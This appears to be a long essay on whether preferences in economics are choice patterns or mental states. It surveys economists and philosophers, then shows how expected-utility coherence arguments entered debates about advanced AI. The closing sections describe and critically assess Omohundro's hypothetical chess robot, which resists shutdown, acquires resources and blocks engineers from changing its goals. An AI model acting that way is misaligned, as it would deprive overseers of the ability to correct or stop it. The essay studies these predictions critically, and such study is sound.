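Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, gives an example that doesn't involve brains. In the standard theory, the price of an asset is p = E[mx], where x is what the asset will pay and m depends on the investors' utility. Suppose for simplicity that m is the same in every outcome. A share costs 90 dollars because investors expect it to pay 100 and m is 0.9. Then the price falls to 81. Perhaps investors still expect 100 but m has fallen to 0.81, or m is still 0.9 and they now expect only 90. Both changes lead to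 the same price, so, as with Ana's green paste, we can't tell from the price whether preferences or beliefs changed.

We could ask investors what they expect. Smith adds that if their survey answers predict later prices, someone could make money by using them. Two theories that agree about today's prices can therefore disagree about how prices relate to surveys. Gul and Pesendorfer could say that an economic theory is only about the prices, but an investor would have little reason to agree.

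In his 1992 essay *Why Look under the Hood?*, Hausman had made a more general argument for looking inside. A used-car buyer cares only about how the car will run, but she has reason to open the hood because a short test drive can't show her all its future trips. An economist who cares only about choices is in the same position when a new tax or product puts people in situations where she hasn't observed them. Hausman's 2008 reply to Gul and Pesendorfer, *Mindless or Mindful Economics*, also rejected their limit on evidence.

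### Bernheim between the two sides

Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, thinks that advocates and critics often use similar language about different things. He tries to separate these with a few equations. Let y be what a person buys, x the things economists usually record, such as prices and income, and ω everything else that affects her. Then

y = f(x, ω).

If z is the activity in her brain, a neuroeconomist wants to know how it arises, z = Z(x, ω), and how it leads to a purchase, y = Y(z, x, ω). An economist usually wants to know only how purchases vary with x, and treats ω as noise.

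Suppose a government wants to know how much less lemonade people will buy if it taxes each bottle ten cents. If two theories of the brain imply the same fall in sales, the government doesn't need to know which is right. If they imply different falls, it could in principle compare sales in places with and without the tax. Bernheim finds this a strong reason for scepticism. He also doubts that a model built up from neurons would help answer such a question, since an economist would average out most of its detail.

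Camerer and colleagues compared their program to the theory of the firm. Economists once treated a firm as a box that turned labour and capital into output, and later learned a lot by studying the contracts inside. Bernheim considers the analogy misleading because economists looked inside the firm to study trade between people, and there is no such trade inside a mind. He adds that models of the brain also leave things unexplained. He compares the problem to a Russian doll, with a deeper explanation inside each one, and asks whether good economics requires mastery of string theory.

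Bernheim nevertheless does not think economists should ignore the brain. Neural data might help when the ideal sales data do not exist, for example because no government has tried the tax. He wants neuroeconomists to say which standard question they could help answer and how, and thinks what they had offered was too vague to convince sceptics.

So it may be true both that brain data can't refute the model and that it can improve predictions. When neuroeconomists ask whether people really maximize utility, they usually want to know how people decide. Gul and Pesendorfer take the question to be whether choices are consistent, which a brain scan can't settle. If Ana's purchases pass GARP because of her envelopes, Gul and Pesendorfer can say that she maximizes utility and a neuroeconomist can say that she doesn't, even though they agree about everything she does.

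### Welfare by definition

Gul and Pesendorfer's second argument is about welfare. In standard economics, they write, x is better than y for a person if and only if she would choose x over y, given the opportunity. In his slides, Gul calls this a definition, which evidence can't disprove. An economist who recommends something people wouldn't choose, because it would make them happier, is asking them to change their preferences or asking someone in authority to overrule them. Gul and Pesendorfer call this "social activism".

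Smith objects that every standard of welfare involves a value judgment. Economists have to decide, for example, whether to add up everyone's utilities or look only at the person who is worst off. This doesn't quite answer Gul and Pesendorfer, who are discussing how to tell whether one person is better off, before anyone combines different people's utilities. But a similar objection applies there. If "better for Ana" just means "what Ana would choose", then arguing that a government should give her what she would choose requires a reason beyond that definition, such as respect for her freedom or the assumption that she knows what is good for her.

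Kőszegi and Rabin argued in the same volume that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times, and Ana would rather win 100 dollars if the next flip is tails than 120 dollars if it is heads. If she cares only about the money, she must wrongly think tails is more likely, and she would do better by her own standards by taking the other bet. But her choice alone doesn't show this, because she might enjoy winning on tails. To call it a mistake, we have to assume something about what she cares about. Economists make such assumptions whenever they infer beliefs from bets, as Savage did.

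The definition of welfare also refers to what people "would choose, given the opportunity", and their choice may depend on how the opportunity arises. The students chose the long trial when asked afterwards. If Kahneman and colleagues are right about the towel, the students would have chosen the short one after 60 seconds in the water. To keep welfare based on choice in such cases, Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed counting x as better than y only if people never choose y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. The two trials would then have no ranking unless we had grounds to disregard one of the choices.

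Bernheim and Rangel allow evidence from psychology or neuroscience to justify ignoring a choice when judging someone's welfare. In one of their examples, American tourists in Britain step in front of cars because they look left, though they know that the traffic comes from the right. The tourists don't prefer being hit. Evidence about where their attention was would justify ignoring that choice, while we continue to judge their welfare by their other choices.

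### A machine in the black box

Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, leaves neuroeconomics aside and argues that standard economics already depends on more than choices. Suppose something inside a black box picks x over y. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, it is better off with x. If we then learn that the box contains a machine, Schipper thinks most economists would find it absurd to include the machine in an analysis of welfare, even though its choice has not changed. He illustrates this by rewriting Gul and Pesendorfer's story about temptation so that a machine craves a hamburger at lunchtime and exercises self-control.

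We cannot tell from any set of choices whether there is a person in the box. For any finite list of menus, one can build a machine that stores any given person's choice from each menu and repeats it. The engineer's second program, which chose between gambles by looking them up in a table, was such a machine.

Some readers may be willing to give machines welfare if they have preferences. For them Schipper adds a theorem: no general procedure can decide, for every machine, whether its choices satisfy a given consistent list of axioms. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Take any program and input, and build a machine that works as follows:

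1. It runs the program on the input.
2. If the program finishes, the machine chooses from whatever menu we gave it, by a rule that satisfies the axioms.

The machine's choices satisfy the axioms if and only if the program finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether a machine's choices satisfy the axioms could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Turing showed is impossible.

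The theorem is less damaging than it sounds. Schipper considers only finitely many options, so if a machine answers every menu, we can write down its answers and check them. The difficulty comes from machines that may never answer, and an economist could give them a deadline. A deadline would not address the simpler point about stored answers, which also applies to machines that always answer.

Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that economists decide whose welfare matters before they apply the definition, and that this is a moral decision outside economic theory. That division of labour seems reasonable to me, but it means an economist needs to know something about the chooser besides its choices.

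### Where things stood in 2010

By 2010 the logical part of the dispute was fairly clear. A brain scan can't contradict a model that describes only choices, but it might still help economists choose between models or predict choices they haven't observed. Dietrich and List later called Gul and Pesendorfer's position an especially radical form of behaviorism.

In 2008 Padoa-Schioppa wrote that neuroscience could contribute to economics only by improving psychological theories that in turn improve economic models. He thought that "the jury is still out" on whether this would happen. *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* defended research on single cells against Gul and Pesendorfer, and accused them of arbitrarily excluding some facts about how people process information but not others. It was more sceptical of the better-known studies that used brain scans to test ideas from behavioural economics.

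Looking back in 2015, Smith thought psychology had made modest but real contributions, especially in finance, where it had helped explain the effects of limited attention. He couldn't think of much that neuroscience had contributed. No measure of happiness had replaced choice as the usual standard of welfare. He thought Gul and Pesendorfer's logic was weak, but that their warnings about the difficulty of using brain data had been correct so far.

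## What philosophers of economics have argued since 2012

Gul and Pesendorfer were economists defending the way many economists already worked. Most philosophers of economics thought they were wrong, but in the past decade several have defended behaviorism. Their claim is only about what "prefer" means in economics, and they don't deny that people have minds. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) describes an economist who can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind, but who uses "prefers" in her model only for a pattern of choice.

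### Hausman's total evaluations

Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), infers what preferences must be from how economists use them. Economists assume that a person's preferences are complete and transitive, and that she chooses the highest-ranked option she believes she can get. On these assumptions, only her preferences, beliefs and constraints such as prices determine what she does. A promise or a fear can therefore influence her choice only through her preferences.

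Hausman concludes that a preference is a total comparative evaluation. When Ana chooses a restaurant, she can rank the options by taste, price or how much her uncle would enjoy them, but each of these rankings is partial. Her preferences are her total ranking, which reflects everything she considers relevant. On Sen's account, Ana keeps quiet in the prisoner's dilemma although she would prefer to go free. In Hausman's usage, she prefers to keep quiet, and people who know their options never choose against their preferences.

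The philosopher Erik Angner objected in 2018 that Hausman's view of preferences as total rankings demands too much thought from people. Hausman replied that a total ranking need not be careful and that parts of it may rest on whim. He treats a complete ranking of everything as an idealization, which is harmless when someone is choosing among a few cars she has already looked at.

### The argument from scientific practice

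Dietrich and List defend mentalism by comparing economics with other sciences. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of four mistakes. Three are assuming that the evidence economists may use is fixed forever, confusing a theory's content with the evidence for it, and assuming that what we can't observe doesn't exist. The fourth, which they call the "maximization dogma", is the demand that economic theories represent choices as the maximization of some function. They reply that only research can show which form of theory works best. For example, Kant thought that space had to obey Euclid's geometry, and Einstein's general theory of relativity showed that it doesn't. Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people look for an option that is good enough, not for the best one. His theory may be wrong, but we can't reject it just because of its form.

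Their argument that preferences are real has three premises:

1. The best economic theories of decision making include something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In a normal science, we provisionally accept that whatever our best theories are committed to is real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Dietrich and List think economists should treat preferences the way particle physicists treated the Higgs boson, whose existence their theory implied long before anyone detected it.

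The exception in the second premise matters because many answers to Osborne and Rubinstein's questionnaire were intransitive, which is one reason to doubt the theories. Dietrich and List reply that a theory can simplify a mental state, just as a physical theory simplifies a planet. The reply is fair, but it leaves them with the modest conclusion that something in people roughly corresponds to a preference ranking.

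A model can also fit a person's choices without matching the process that produced them. Dietrich and List cite the economist Peter Wakker, who distinguishes models that only describe the observations correctly from models whose internal processes also match reality. When Ana divides her money between two envelopes, the utility function xy describes her purchases correctly, but she isn't comparing bundles of goods.

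Dietrich and List also point to linguistics, where behaviorism was once influential. Noam Chomsky argued that it couldn't explain how children learn to speak. Children hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes that we would expect if they learned by random trial and error. Mentalism helped linguists explain this specific fact. The comparison gives economists a reason to try mentalist theories, but those theories still need successes in economics.

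None of this implies that preferences are brain states. Perhaps Ana's mental life could not change unless her brain did. Some neuroeconomists infer from this dependence that the best explanation of her choices must be about her brain, which Dietrich and List call a fallacy. For example, suppose a cat goes to the kitchen because it wants to eat and believes there is food there. The same explanation lets us predict that the cat will go to the living room if it smells food there instead. Someone who had described the first trip neuron by neuron would need a new description to predict the second. Dietrich and List conclude that Gul and Pesendorfer's better arguments support a "brainless economics", not a mindless one.

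### Can a pattern explain a choice?

Economists often explain choices by citing preferences. But if preferring coffee is the same thing as choosing it, then "Ana chose coffee because she preferred it" means that she chose coffee because she chose it. Nothing can cause itself, so behaviorists seem unable to explain choices this way, an objection called the argument from causality.

A behaviorist can answer that a preference is a pattern across many choices, so it isn't the same thing as today's choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, discusses the complaints that behaviorists explain a choice by citing the choice itself and that they fail to identify causes. She argues that both complaints assume a view of explanation that behaviorists should reject in favor of a unificationist one, on which we explain a fact by fitting it into a pattern that covers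 many others. If the formula xy covers a hundred of Ana's purchases, it explains Tuesday's purchase by showing that it fits the same pattern as the others.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, quotes a similar point that Ian Little made in 1949. On Little's view, a map of Ana's preferences can explain her purchases even if we drew it from those same purchases. He wrote that "the terrain of England really is explained by a map of England", although the map comes from the terrain.

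The utility function xy explains Ana's purchases in the same way whether she compares bundles or uses envelopes, so it doesn't show how she chooses. An economist forecasting the effect of a tax may not need to know that, but someone who wants to know which of two free bundles Ana will take does, because the answer depends on how she has been choosing.

Some philosophers have suggested that behaviorists can give causal explanations too. They rely on the interventionist account of causation, which says roughly that X causes Y if some possible change to X would change Y while everything else that affects Y stayed the same. Choices can cause other choices in this sense. For example, if you hadn't chosen to turn on the gas, you wouldn't have chosen to light it.

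Beck argues that this doesn't help with the connections economists care about, because there the choices have a common cause and neither causes the other. Suppose Ana chooses coffee over tea. By the independence axiom, she should also choose a coin toss that might win her coffee over the same toss for tea. A pill that made coffee taste horrible would probably change both choices, but only by changing something that causes both. To test whether the first choice causes the second, we would have to change the first alone, which means interfering at the last moment, perhaps by pushing her hand towards the tea. She would then take the tea but still pick the coin toss for coffee, because whatever made her want coffee would still be there.

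A behaviorist might say that if someone pushes Ana's hand, the movement is not her choice, and that changing her choice means changing whatever produces it. Beck considers a similar reply and asks how the resulting view differs from functionalism.

His argument works well against someone who identifies preferences with actual choices, but it is less clear that it works against someone who identifies them with dispositions. "The glass broke because it was fragile" is not circular, since it implies that a light knock was enough. Similarly, "Ana took the coffee because she is disposed to take coffee" implies that her choice wasn't a fluke. But the first explanation is informative partly because we assume some structure behind the glass's fragility, as a mentalist does with Ana's preference.

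Behaviorists can also look for causes in the circumstances. If to ascribe a preference is to say what a person chooses in each context, then a change in context can cause a change in her choice, and an economist can rewrite claims about preferences as claims about contexts. Beck tests this on an example from Guala. Tony and Vince both refuse to contribute to a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give, and he is sorry that the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did.

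Tony would contribute if he came to expect contributions from his neighbours, but Vince still wouldn't. A behaviorist can state this difference by including expectations in the context, but Guala objects that expectations are mental states, which behaviorists wanted to do without. Beck adds that Tony's regret is evidence of the difference before anybody's expectations change. Regret makes sense as evidence if it tells us what motivates Tony. A behaviorist could treat it as a statistical predictor and get the same prediction, but she would have no explanation of why regret predicts contributions.

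### Coffee, tea and an important meeting

Thoma begins her argument for behaviorism with an example in which she drinks coffee at breakfast one day and tea the next, although both are available each time. Her flatmate can easily explain the change by saying that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm.

If the options in an economic model are just "coffee" and "tea", the flatmate's choices are inconsistent. The model has to distinguish coffee on an ordinary day from coffee before a meeting, and perhaps also specify whether she is in a hurry and how much milk is left. The preferences in the model are therefore between very detailed options. The flatmate's explanation instead relies on general attitudes, a liking for coffee and a wish to stay calm, which can explain what she does on many different days.

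Thoma thinks a detailed preference explains very little, even if it is a mental state. Suppose we ask a child why she swapped one trading card for another, and she says that she preferred it. Her answer doesn't tell us what she liked about the card. Listing all its features doesn't help, because she may have taken it because of the dragon or in spite of it. If she takes dragons again and again, we can infer that she likes them, but a behaviorist can make that inference too. Thoma is willing to explain choices by desires, and she thinks economic models can help us find those desires even if we don't read the preferences in the models as mental states.

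She also doubts that people usually have such detailed preferences. Half asleep on an ordinary morning, she thinks only about how nice coffee would be. She doesn't consider whether she wants coffee on a day with no meeting and enough milk, though the thought of a meeting would have stopped her. Some psychologists describe choice in a similar way. In one theory, a person considers one feature of an option at a time and decides once the case for it is strong enough, perhaps without considering the rest. Such choices can still be consistent, because people may have learned or evolved habits that avoid harmful inconsistencies.

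A mentalist who insists on total evaluations would have to say that the theory doesn't apply to these choices. A behaviorist can apply it to any consistent chooser, and researchers have applied it to rats and pigeons. The mentalist could answer that people weigh things up unconsciously. Thoma replies that this weighing might lead directly to a choice, and that adding a preference in between explains nothing more. She recommends treating the mechanism as a black box. According to Beck, she adds in her other defence of behaviorism that this keeps the boundary between economics and psychology clear. It also means that economists don't have to rely on any particular theory of how people decide.

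Hausman has replied that choices are no more detailed than mental states. Thoma just drinks coffee one day and tea the next. The economist adds the meeting and the milk to the description, and may have to revise it again next week if Thoma has a sore throat. Hausman thinks we should refine the options as far as the problem requires and accept that the result is an idealization. This seems a good answer to the complaint about detail, but it doesn't show that Thoma forms a total evaluation when she is half asleep.

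### Beck's case for functionalism

Beck argues that functionalism has all the advantages that Thoma claims for behaviorism. Like a behaviorist, a functionalist can treat a mechanism as a black box, because she needs to know only what it does, not how it works. She can also keep economics separate from neuroscience and ascribe the same preference to agents with quite different mechanisms.

Thoma had rejected functionalism because the preferences in economic models don't play the same role as everyday desires. Beck sees no reason why they should, since many functionalists let scientific theories define the roles of mental states. He proposes that Thoma's preference could be the whole mechanism that makes her choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings. She need not be aware of all of it, and the part that responds to meetings can be inactive most of the time.

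Beck agrees that citing a preference doesn't tell us much about a single choice, but he points out that this is true on every account, including Hausman's, where people choose what they prefer almost by definition. He thinks preferences are better at explaining large sets of choices, because they limit what the mechanism behind those choices can be like. Suppose we observe Thoma only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea perfectly summarizes the choices we observe, but it is wrong as a description of her mechanism, because it rules out one that responds to meetings.

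Beck compares explaining a choice by a preference to what Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call a program explanation. For example, a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. Some particular molecule breaks the glass, but at that temperature another would have done so if that one hadn't. The temperature explains the crack without identifying the molecule, and a preference can similarly explain a choice without identifying the process in the brain. Beck thinks behaviorists can't give such explanations because they refuse to say anything about what lies behind choices.

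This is a good objection to behaviorists who count only past choices. A behaviorist who says that Thoma would always choose coffee over tea is also wrong about the day of the meeting, but once the behaviorist corrects this, she and Beck agree about every choice Thoma would make. Beck adds that something in Thoma produces these choices, which few behaviorists would deny. So Guala's worry that functionalism is too easy to satisfy also applies to Beck's version.

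A functionalist could require that the mechanism, besides producing the right choices, have separate parts for beliefs and preferences, so that new information changes the choice but not the preference. A program that ranks tasks by their estimated length could pass this test, because we can change an estimate without changing the ranking rule. The engineer's table of gambles would fail, because if one of the prizes turned out to be worthless, the engineer would have to rewrite every entry that involves it. This version of functionalism includes a claim that a behaviorist might deny, but it applies to fewer agents, so it loses some of the generality that Thoma values.

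Beck also criticizes Thoma's response to the argument from belief. Thoma accepts that economists must describe options as the agent sees them. As Beck summarizes Thoma's rule, the description must be consistent with the agent's beliefs and include any feature the agent perceives that would affect her choice. Suppose a dinner guest notices both that an apple is the last one and that the bowl is blue. If only the number of apples affects what she does, the economist includes the number and leaves out the colour.

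Beck asks why the number makes a difference and the colour doesn't. The obvious answer is that the guest cares about the number. Thoma's rule would then pick out exactly the features that the guest's preferences respond to, and other philosophers had already proposed choosing descriptions that way. In Beck's view, Thoma has used information about preferences without calling it that.

Thoma could answer that experiments can show which features matter. We change the number of apples, then the colour of the bowl, and see what the guest does, without having to know why she reacts to one and not the other. That seems right about the procedure, but it makes the two rules equivalent in practice, so it gives an economist no reason to prefer Thoma's.

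### Positions between the two camps

In his 2019 paper, Guala rejects both the mentalist and the behaviorist labels. He thinks preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs, and that different things can underlie them. Ana may be disposed to choose the cheaper of two similar offers because of what she thinks and wants, while a committee may have the same disposition because of its voting rules. Calling the preference mental would fit Ana but not obviously the committee, and calling it behavior would leave out the beliefs on which it depends. Hausman has accepted part of this criticism and now limits mentalism to human preferences. The variety of things that can underlie a preference helps explain why economists can use the same theory for people and firms, but it also means that we can't learn from the theory alone what underlies a preference.

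Interpretivism is the view that an agent has the preferences that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. In his 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis asked how we could work out a person's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him. Lewis thought decision theory would help, because he saw it as a "systematic exposition of the consequences of certain well-chosen platitudes" about belief, desire, preference and choice. Daniel Dennett described the "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We take this stance toward a cat when we say that it wants to eat and thinks there is food in the kitchen.

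Interpretivists assign beliefs and preferences together, so they can explain why someone eats wasabi when she thinks it is avocado. They also look for an interpretation that makes sense of the agent as a whole. If a guest declines the last apple, supposing that she is being polite makes better sense of her than calling her inconsistent, especially if she also lets others go through doors first.

Interpretivists and mentalists disagree about cases where two interpretations are equally good. For example, Ana's bets on rain might come from a low credence in rain, or from a higher one if she cares less about money on rainy days. If nothing she ever says or does favours either interpretation, an interpretivist can say there is no further fact about which is right, while a mentalist can say one of them may still describe her state of mind correctly. They may also disagree about a machine that behaves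 exactly like Ana in every situation but looks up each response in an enormous table. If interpretation depends only on behaviour, the machine has her preferences. Lewis could have rejected this conclusion because, as a functionalist, he also cared about what causes behaviour.

The choice between the two readings may also depend on what we use decision theory for. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, which treats credences and utilities as psychologically real, with a behavioristic one, which treats them only as representing a person's preferences. According to Dietrich and List, he favours the mentalistic reading for explaining choices and the behavioristic one for saying how people should choose.

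It can make sense to give advice with a theory that doesn't describe anything in the mind, as Ben's case shows. Ben multiplies his values where Ana would add her utilities, yet his preferences obey all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If utilities only represent preferences, "maximize expected utility" means only that his preferences should obey the axioms, and they already do. If it means that he should maximize the expected value of the numbers he really uses, he is doing something wrong. But the axioms don't support that criticism, so a critic needs a separate argument that he should add instead of multiply.

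The positions compare as follows.

| Position | What a preference is | Can it cause a choice? | What evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman | A ranking by everything the person considers relevant | Yes, together with beliefs | Choices, and anything that shows what she believes and values |
| Dietrich and List | A real mental state, distinct from the brain processes beneath it | Yes | Choices, verbal reports and sometimes brain data |
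| Beck | Whatever plays the role that economic theory gives to preferences | Yes | Choices, and other signs of motivation such as regret |
| Clarke, as Beck reports him | What a person would choose in given circumstances | No, but a change in the circumstances can | Choices and the circumstances in which people make them |
| Vredenburgh | A pattern in choices | It can explain a choice without causing it | Choices |
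| Thoma | Choice between options described as the agent sees them | No, but the desires behind it can | Choices, and beliefs about the options |
| Guala | A disposition that depends on beliefs and can have many bases | Whatever underlies it can | Choices, beliefs and facts about the basis |
| Interpretivism | What the best overall interpretation assigns | Interpretivists disagree | Everything the agent says and does |
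| Okasha, explaining choices | A mental state, with psychologically real utilities | Yes | Choices and psychological evidence |
| Okasha, prescribing choices | The ranking that utilities represent | The advice doesn't depend on it | The person's own ranking, checked against the axioms |

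## Expected utility enters arguments about advanced AI, 2007–2021

From about 2007, writers on artificial intelligence used decision theory to predict what machines not yet built would do. Bales traces their argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both relied on coherence arguments, which try to show that an agent does worse by its own standards if it does not maximize expected utility. If these arguments are right, a capable enough machine might be expected to start maximizing expected utility.

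### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build AI that could understand and rewrite its own program. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that economists already had a theory of how such a machine would behave, even after it had rewritten itself a few times. He conceded that the textbook rational agent is not a very good model of people, but thought it would describe AI much better.

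Omohundro started from the resources a machine uses rather than assuming the axioms, because it is hard to argue that a system with a complicated history will obey any particular list of them. Whatever a machine does takes space, time, matter and usable energy, and a "vulnerability" is anything that uses up these resources with no benefit from the machine's own perspective. Cyclic preferences like the ones that cost Ana 3 dollars are one vulnerability. Others let a bookmaker offer the agent a combination of bets that loses it money however the roulette wheel spins. His version of the theorem is that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected utility maximizer.

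To explain why vulnerabilities would disappear, Omohundro told a story about a bird that saw its reflection in the bumper of his family's car. It took the reflection for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, natural selection would have favoured birds that ignored them. But evolution only corrects mistakes in situations that animals meet, whereas a machine that can inspect its own program can look for mistakes it has not made yet. Omohundro (2009) added in *AGI-08 Talk* that such a machine will have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities, if doing so does not take too many resources.

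A chess robot whose utility is the number of games it wins will try to stop people from turning it off, because it wins no games once it is off. It will also try to get more energy and more computers, since it could win more games with them, and it has no particular reason to care whom it hurts. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would resist an engineer who wanted it to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The robot would do these things even if no programmer had thought of them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) calls such tendencies drives and expects them in advanced AI of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2007) lists four in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

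### Yudkowsky's hospital administrator

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is more careful about what the theorems prove. It discusses a hospital administrator, Robert, who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He could spend 1,000,000 dollars on a liver transplant that saves one child, or 100,000 dollars on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the liver and turns down the dialysis machine, he could have saved two more lives with a tenth of the money. If no such improvement is possible, we can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life, apart from complications with very large purchases. For example, he might accept everything that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life and reject everything that costs more.

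Yudkowsky warns that this does not prove there is a dollar figure in Robert's head. Robert may find it shameful to put a price on a life, and just adjust his list of purchases until he can't see how to save anyone else. If nothing on the list costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. The same point applied to Ana's groceries in the envelope example.

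The essay also describes a money pump that works on people who make the popular choices in Allais's problem. Suppose Ana prefers a sure million dollars to a 90% chance of five million, but prefers a 45% chance of five million to a 50% chance of one million. We tell her we will toss a coin. If it lands heads, she gets nothing, and if it lands tails, she gets whatever a switch is set to, which is currently the sure million.

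1. Before the toss, she has a 50% chance of one million. She pays a cent to move the switch, which gives her a 45% chance of five million.
2. The coin lands tails. She now has a 90% chance of five million and would rather have the sure million, so she pays another cent to move the switch back.

She would have been two cents better off if she had never touched the switch, or one cent better off if the coin had landed heads. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, one that is certain to do worse than another option she had. He describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) later disputed that the theorems people cite support the argument.

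His conclusion concerns how an AI would look to us. Perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, so even a very powerful machine may be going in circles somewhere. But if humans can't find the circles, the machine will look to them as if it had consistent preferences. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses the same wording, and asks whether "we can't view the agent's behavior as being coherent". Both texts are about what an observer can say of the agent, which suits a behaviorist reading.

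### Which steps need something inside the machine

Put together, the two arguments have five steps. Yudkowsky's essay covers only the first three and refers readers to other articles for the rest.

| Step | Claim | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If an agent's choices fit no utilities and probabilities, it will in some situations give up something it values for nothing. | A pattern of choice, and a standard for what counts as a loss |
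| 2 | An advanced AI will no longer have such weaknesses. | If the AI repairs itself, states inside it that it can inspect and change. If others repair it, only that they notice the losses. |
| 3 | It will therefore choose as if it maximized expected utility. | A pattern of choice |
| 4 | It will write its goals down as a utility function and protect that function from change. | A stored goal that helps to produce its choices |
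| 5 | It will resist shutdown and acquire resources. | A pattern of choice, and a utility function about things like chess wins |

The theorem behind the third step does not establish the second or the fourth. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, points out that even if every other kind of agent is exploitable, it doesn't directly follow that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. Real agents can only be approximately rational, because they cannot do the full calculation.

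In Omohundro's version, the second step happens inside the machine, which models itself, finds a conflict among its preferences and rewrites them. The engineer's table of gambles could not do this, even if its entries went in a circle and it lost money every day, because it has no model of itself and no use for the money. Yudkowsky's version is easier for a behaviorist to accept, since he doesn't specify what removes the inconsistencies. He also didn't treat the step as certain, and in another article he gave a probability of 75% that an AI powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have been through strong, general optimization. The exception he had in mind was an AI that becomes powerful because people run a known algorithm on a great deal of hardware and somehow keep it from improving itself.

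Omohundro was clearly a mentalist about the fourth step, at least for machines. He said that a rational agent represents its utilities and its beliefs separately and uses them in different ways. An AI's goals may at first be buried in its algorithms, but he expected it to make them explicit, so that later versions of itself would keep serving them. He also expected it to copy its utility function and lock the copies in safe places. When he listed exceptions to this, he explained all of them by the fact that the function is a physical object:

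- The AI's goal might be about the function itself, for example that the stored function should have the value zero for as long as possible. The best way to achieve that is to overwrite it.
- The function might take up so much memory that it pays to delete parts the AI never expects to use.
- An AI might add a desire for revenge to its function and show this to its rivals, so that they believe its threats.

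These predictions require a stored function, because nobody can lock up or delete a summary of choices. A behaviorist could still keep part of the fourth step. If the robot reliably picks whatever leads to more chess wins, and letting an engineer add checkers leads to fewer, then it won't let the engineer add checkers. That prediction doesn't mention anything inside the robot, but it assumes that the pattern in its choices is about winning at chess.

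### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, challenged that assumption in 2018 in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He argued that coherence arguments can't be used to predict what an intelligent machine will do, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. He did not object to them as advice about how to reason.

Suppose a machine acts twice and can go left or right each time, which makes four possible histories. If it goes left and then right, we give that history a utility of 1 and the others 0.

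| History | Utility |
|---|---|
| left, left | 0 |
| left, right | 1 |
| right, left | 0 |
| right, right | 0 |

Going left first keeps the 1 within reach, and going right next obtains it, so the machine has maximized utility at both steps. If it had gone right twice, we would have put the 1 in the last row. The same method works for any number of steps and actions.

The construction so far covers only what the machine did, but its inconsistency could show in what it would have done. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), a reply to Shah, describes a version that covers this too. It rewards the machine for doing whatever it in fact does in each situation, where a situation includes everything that has happened so far. Suppose our machine would have gone left at the second step if someone had pushed it to the right at the first. We give one point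 for each move that matches its habits, so the four histories in the table get 1, 2, 1 and 0. The machine still gets the maximum by going left and then right. After a push to the right, it gets 1 for going left and 0 for going right again, so it goes left.

This rescues even the victim of a money pump. Ana started with A and 3 dollars and paid a dollar each to swap A for B, B for C and C for A. If her utility depends only on what she holds, the three trades require

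u(A, 3) ≤ u(B, 2) ≤ u(C, 1) ≤ u(A, 0).

But if she values money, u(A, 0) must be less than u(A, 3), so no such function exists. If her utility can depend on the whole history, we can use a function that gives 10 points for going all the way round and 1 for each dollar she has left. Going round is then worth 10 and refusing the first trade is worth 3. She still values money under this function, since of two histories that are otherwise alike, the one that leaves her richer has higher utility.

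That is close to the unlimited redescription of options that Broome wanted to rule out, but some histories are worth paying for. Grace imagines an airline that sells someone a ticket to Paris and then a ticket home. The traveller ends up where she started with less money, and the airline may boast that it has money-pumped her, but she isn't worried because she wanted to spend some time in Paris.

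This construction can't predict what the machine will do next, because we can write down the function only after we know the history. It also means that the fifth step of the argument doesn't follow from the third. A robot that lies on the ground twitching until somebody turns it off is maximizing expected utility, if the function gives 1 to exactly that history. It has no reason to resist being turned off, since resisting would produce a different history. The chess robot resists because its utility is the number of games it wins, but the theorem doesn't imply that an AI's utility will depend on anything of that kind.

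Shah agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, but he pointed out that this is a fact about the people who build robots, so the argument depends on such facts as well as on mathematics. In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Fernandez accepted Shah's reasoning as technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between obeying the axioms and having goals.

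### Ngo on states and histories

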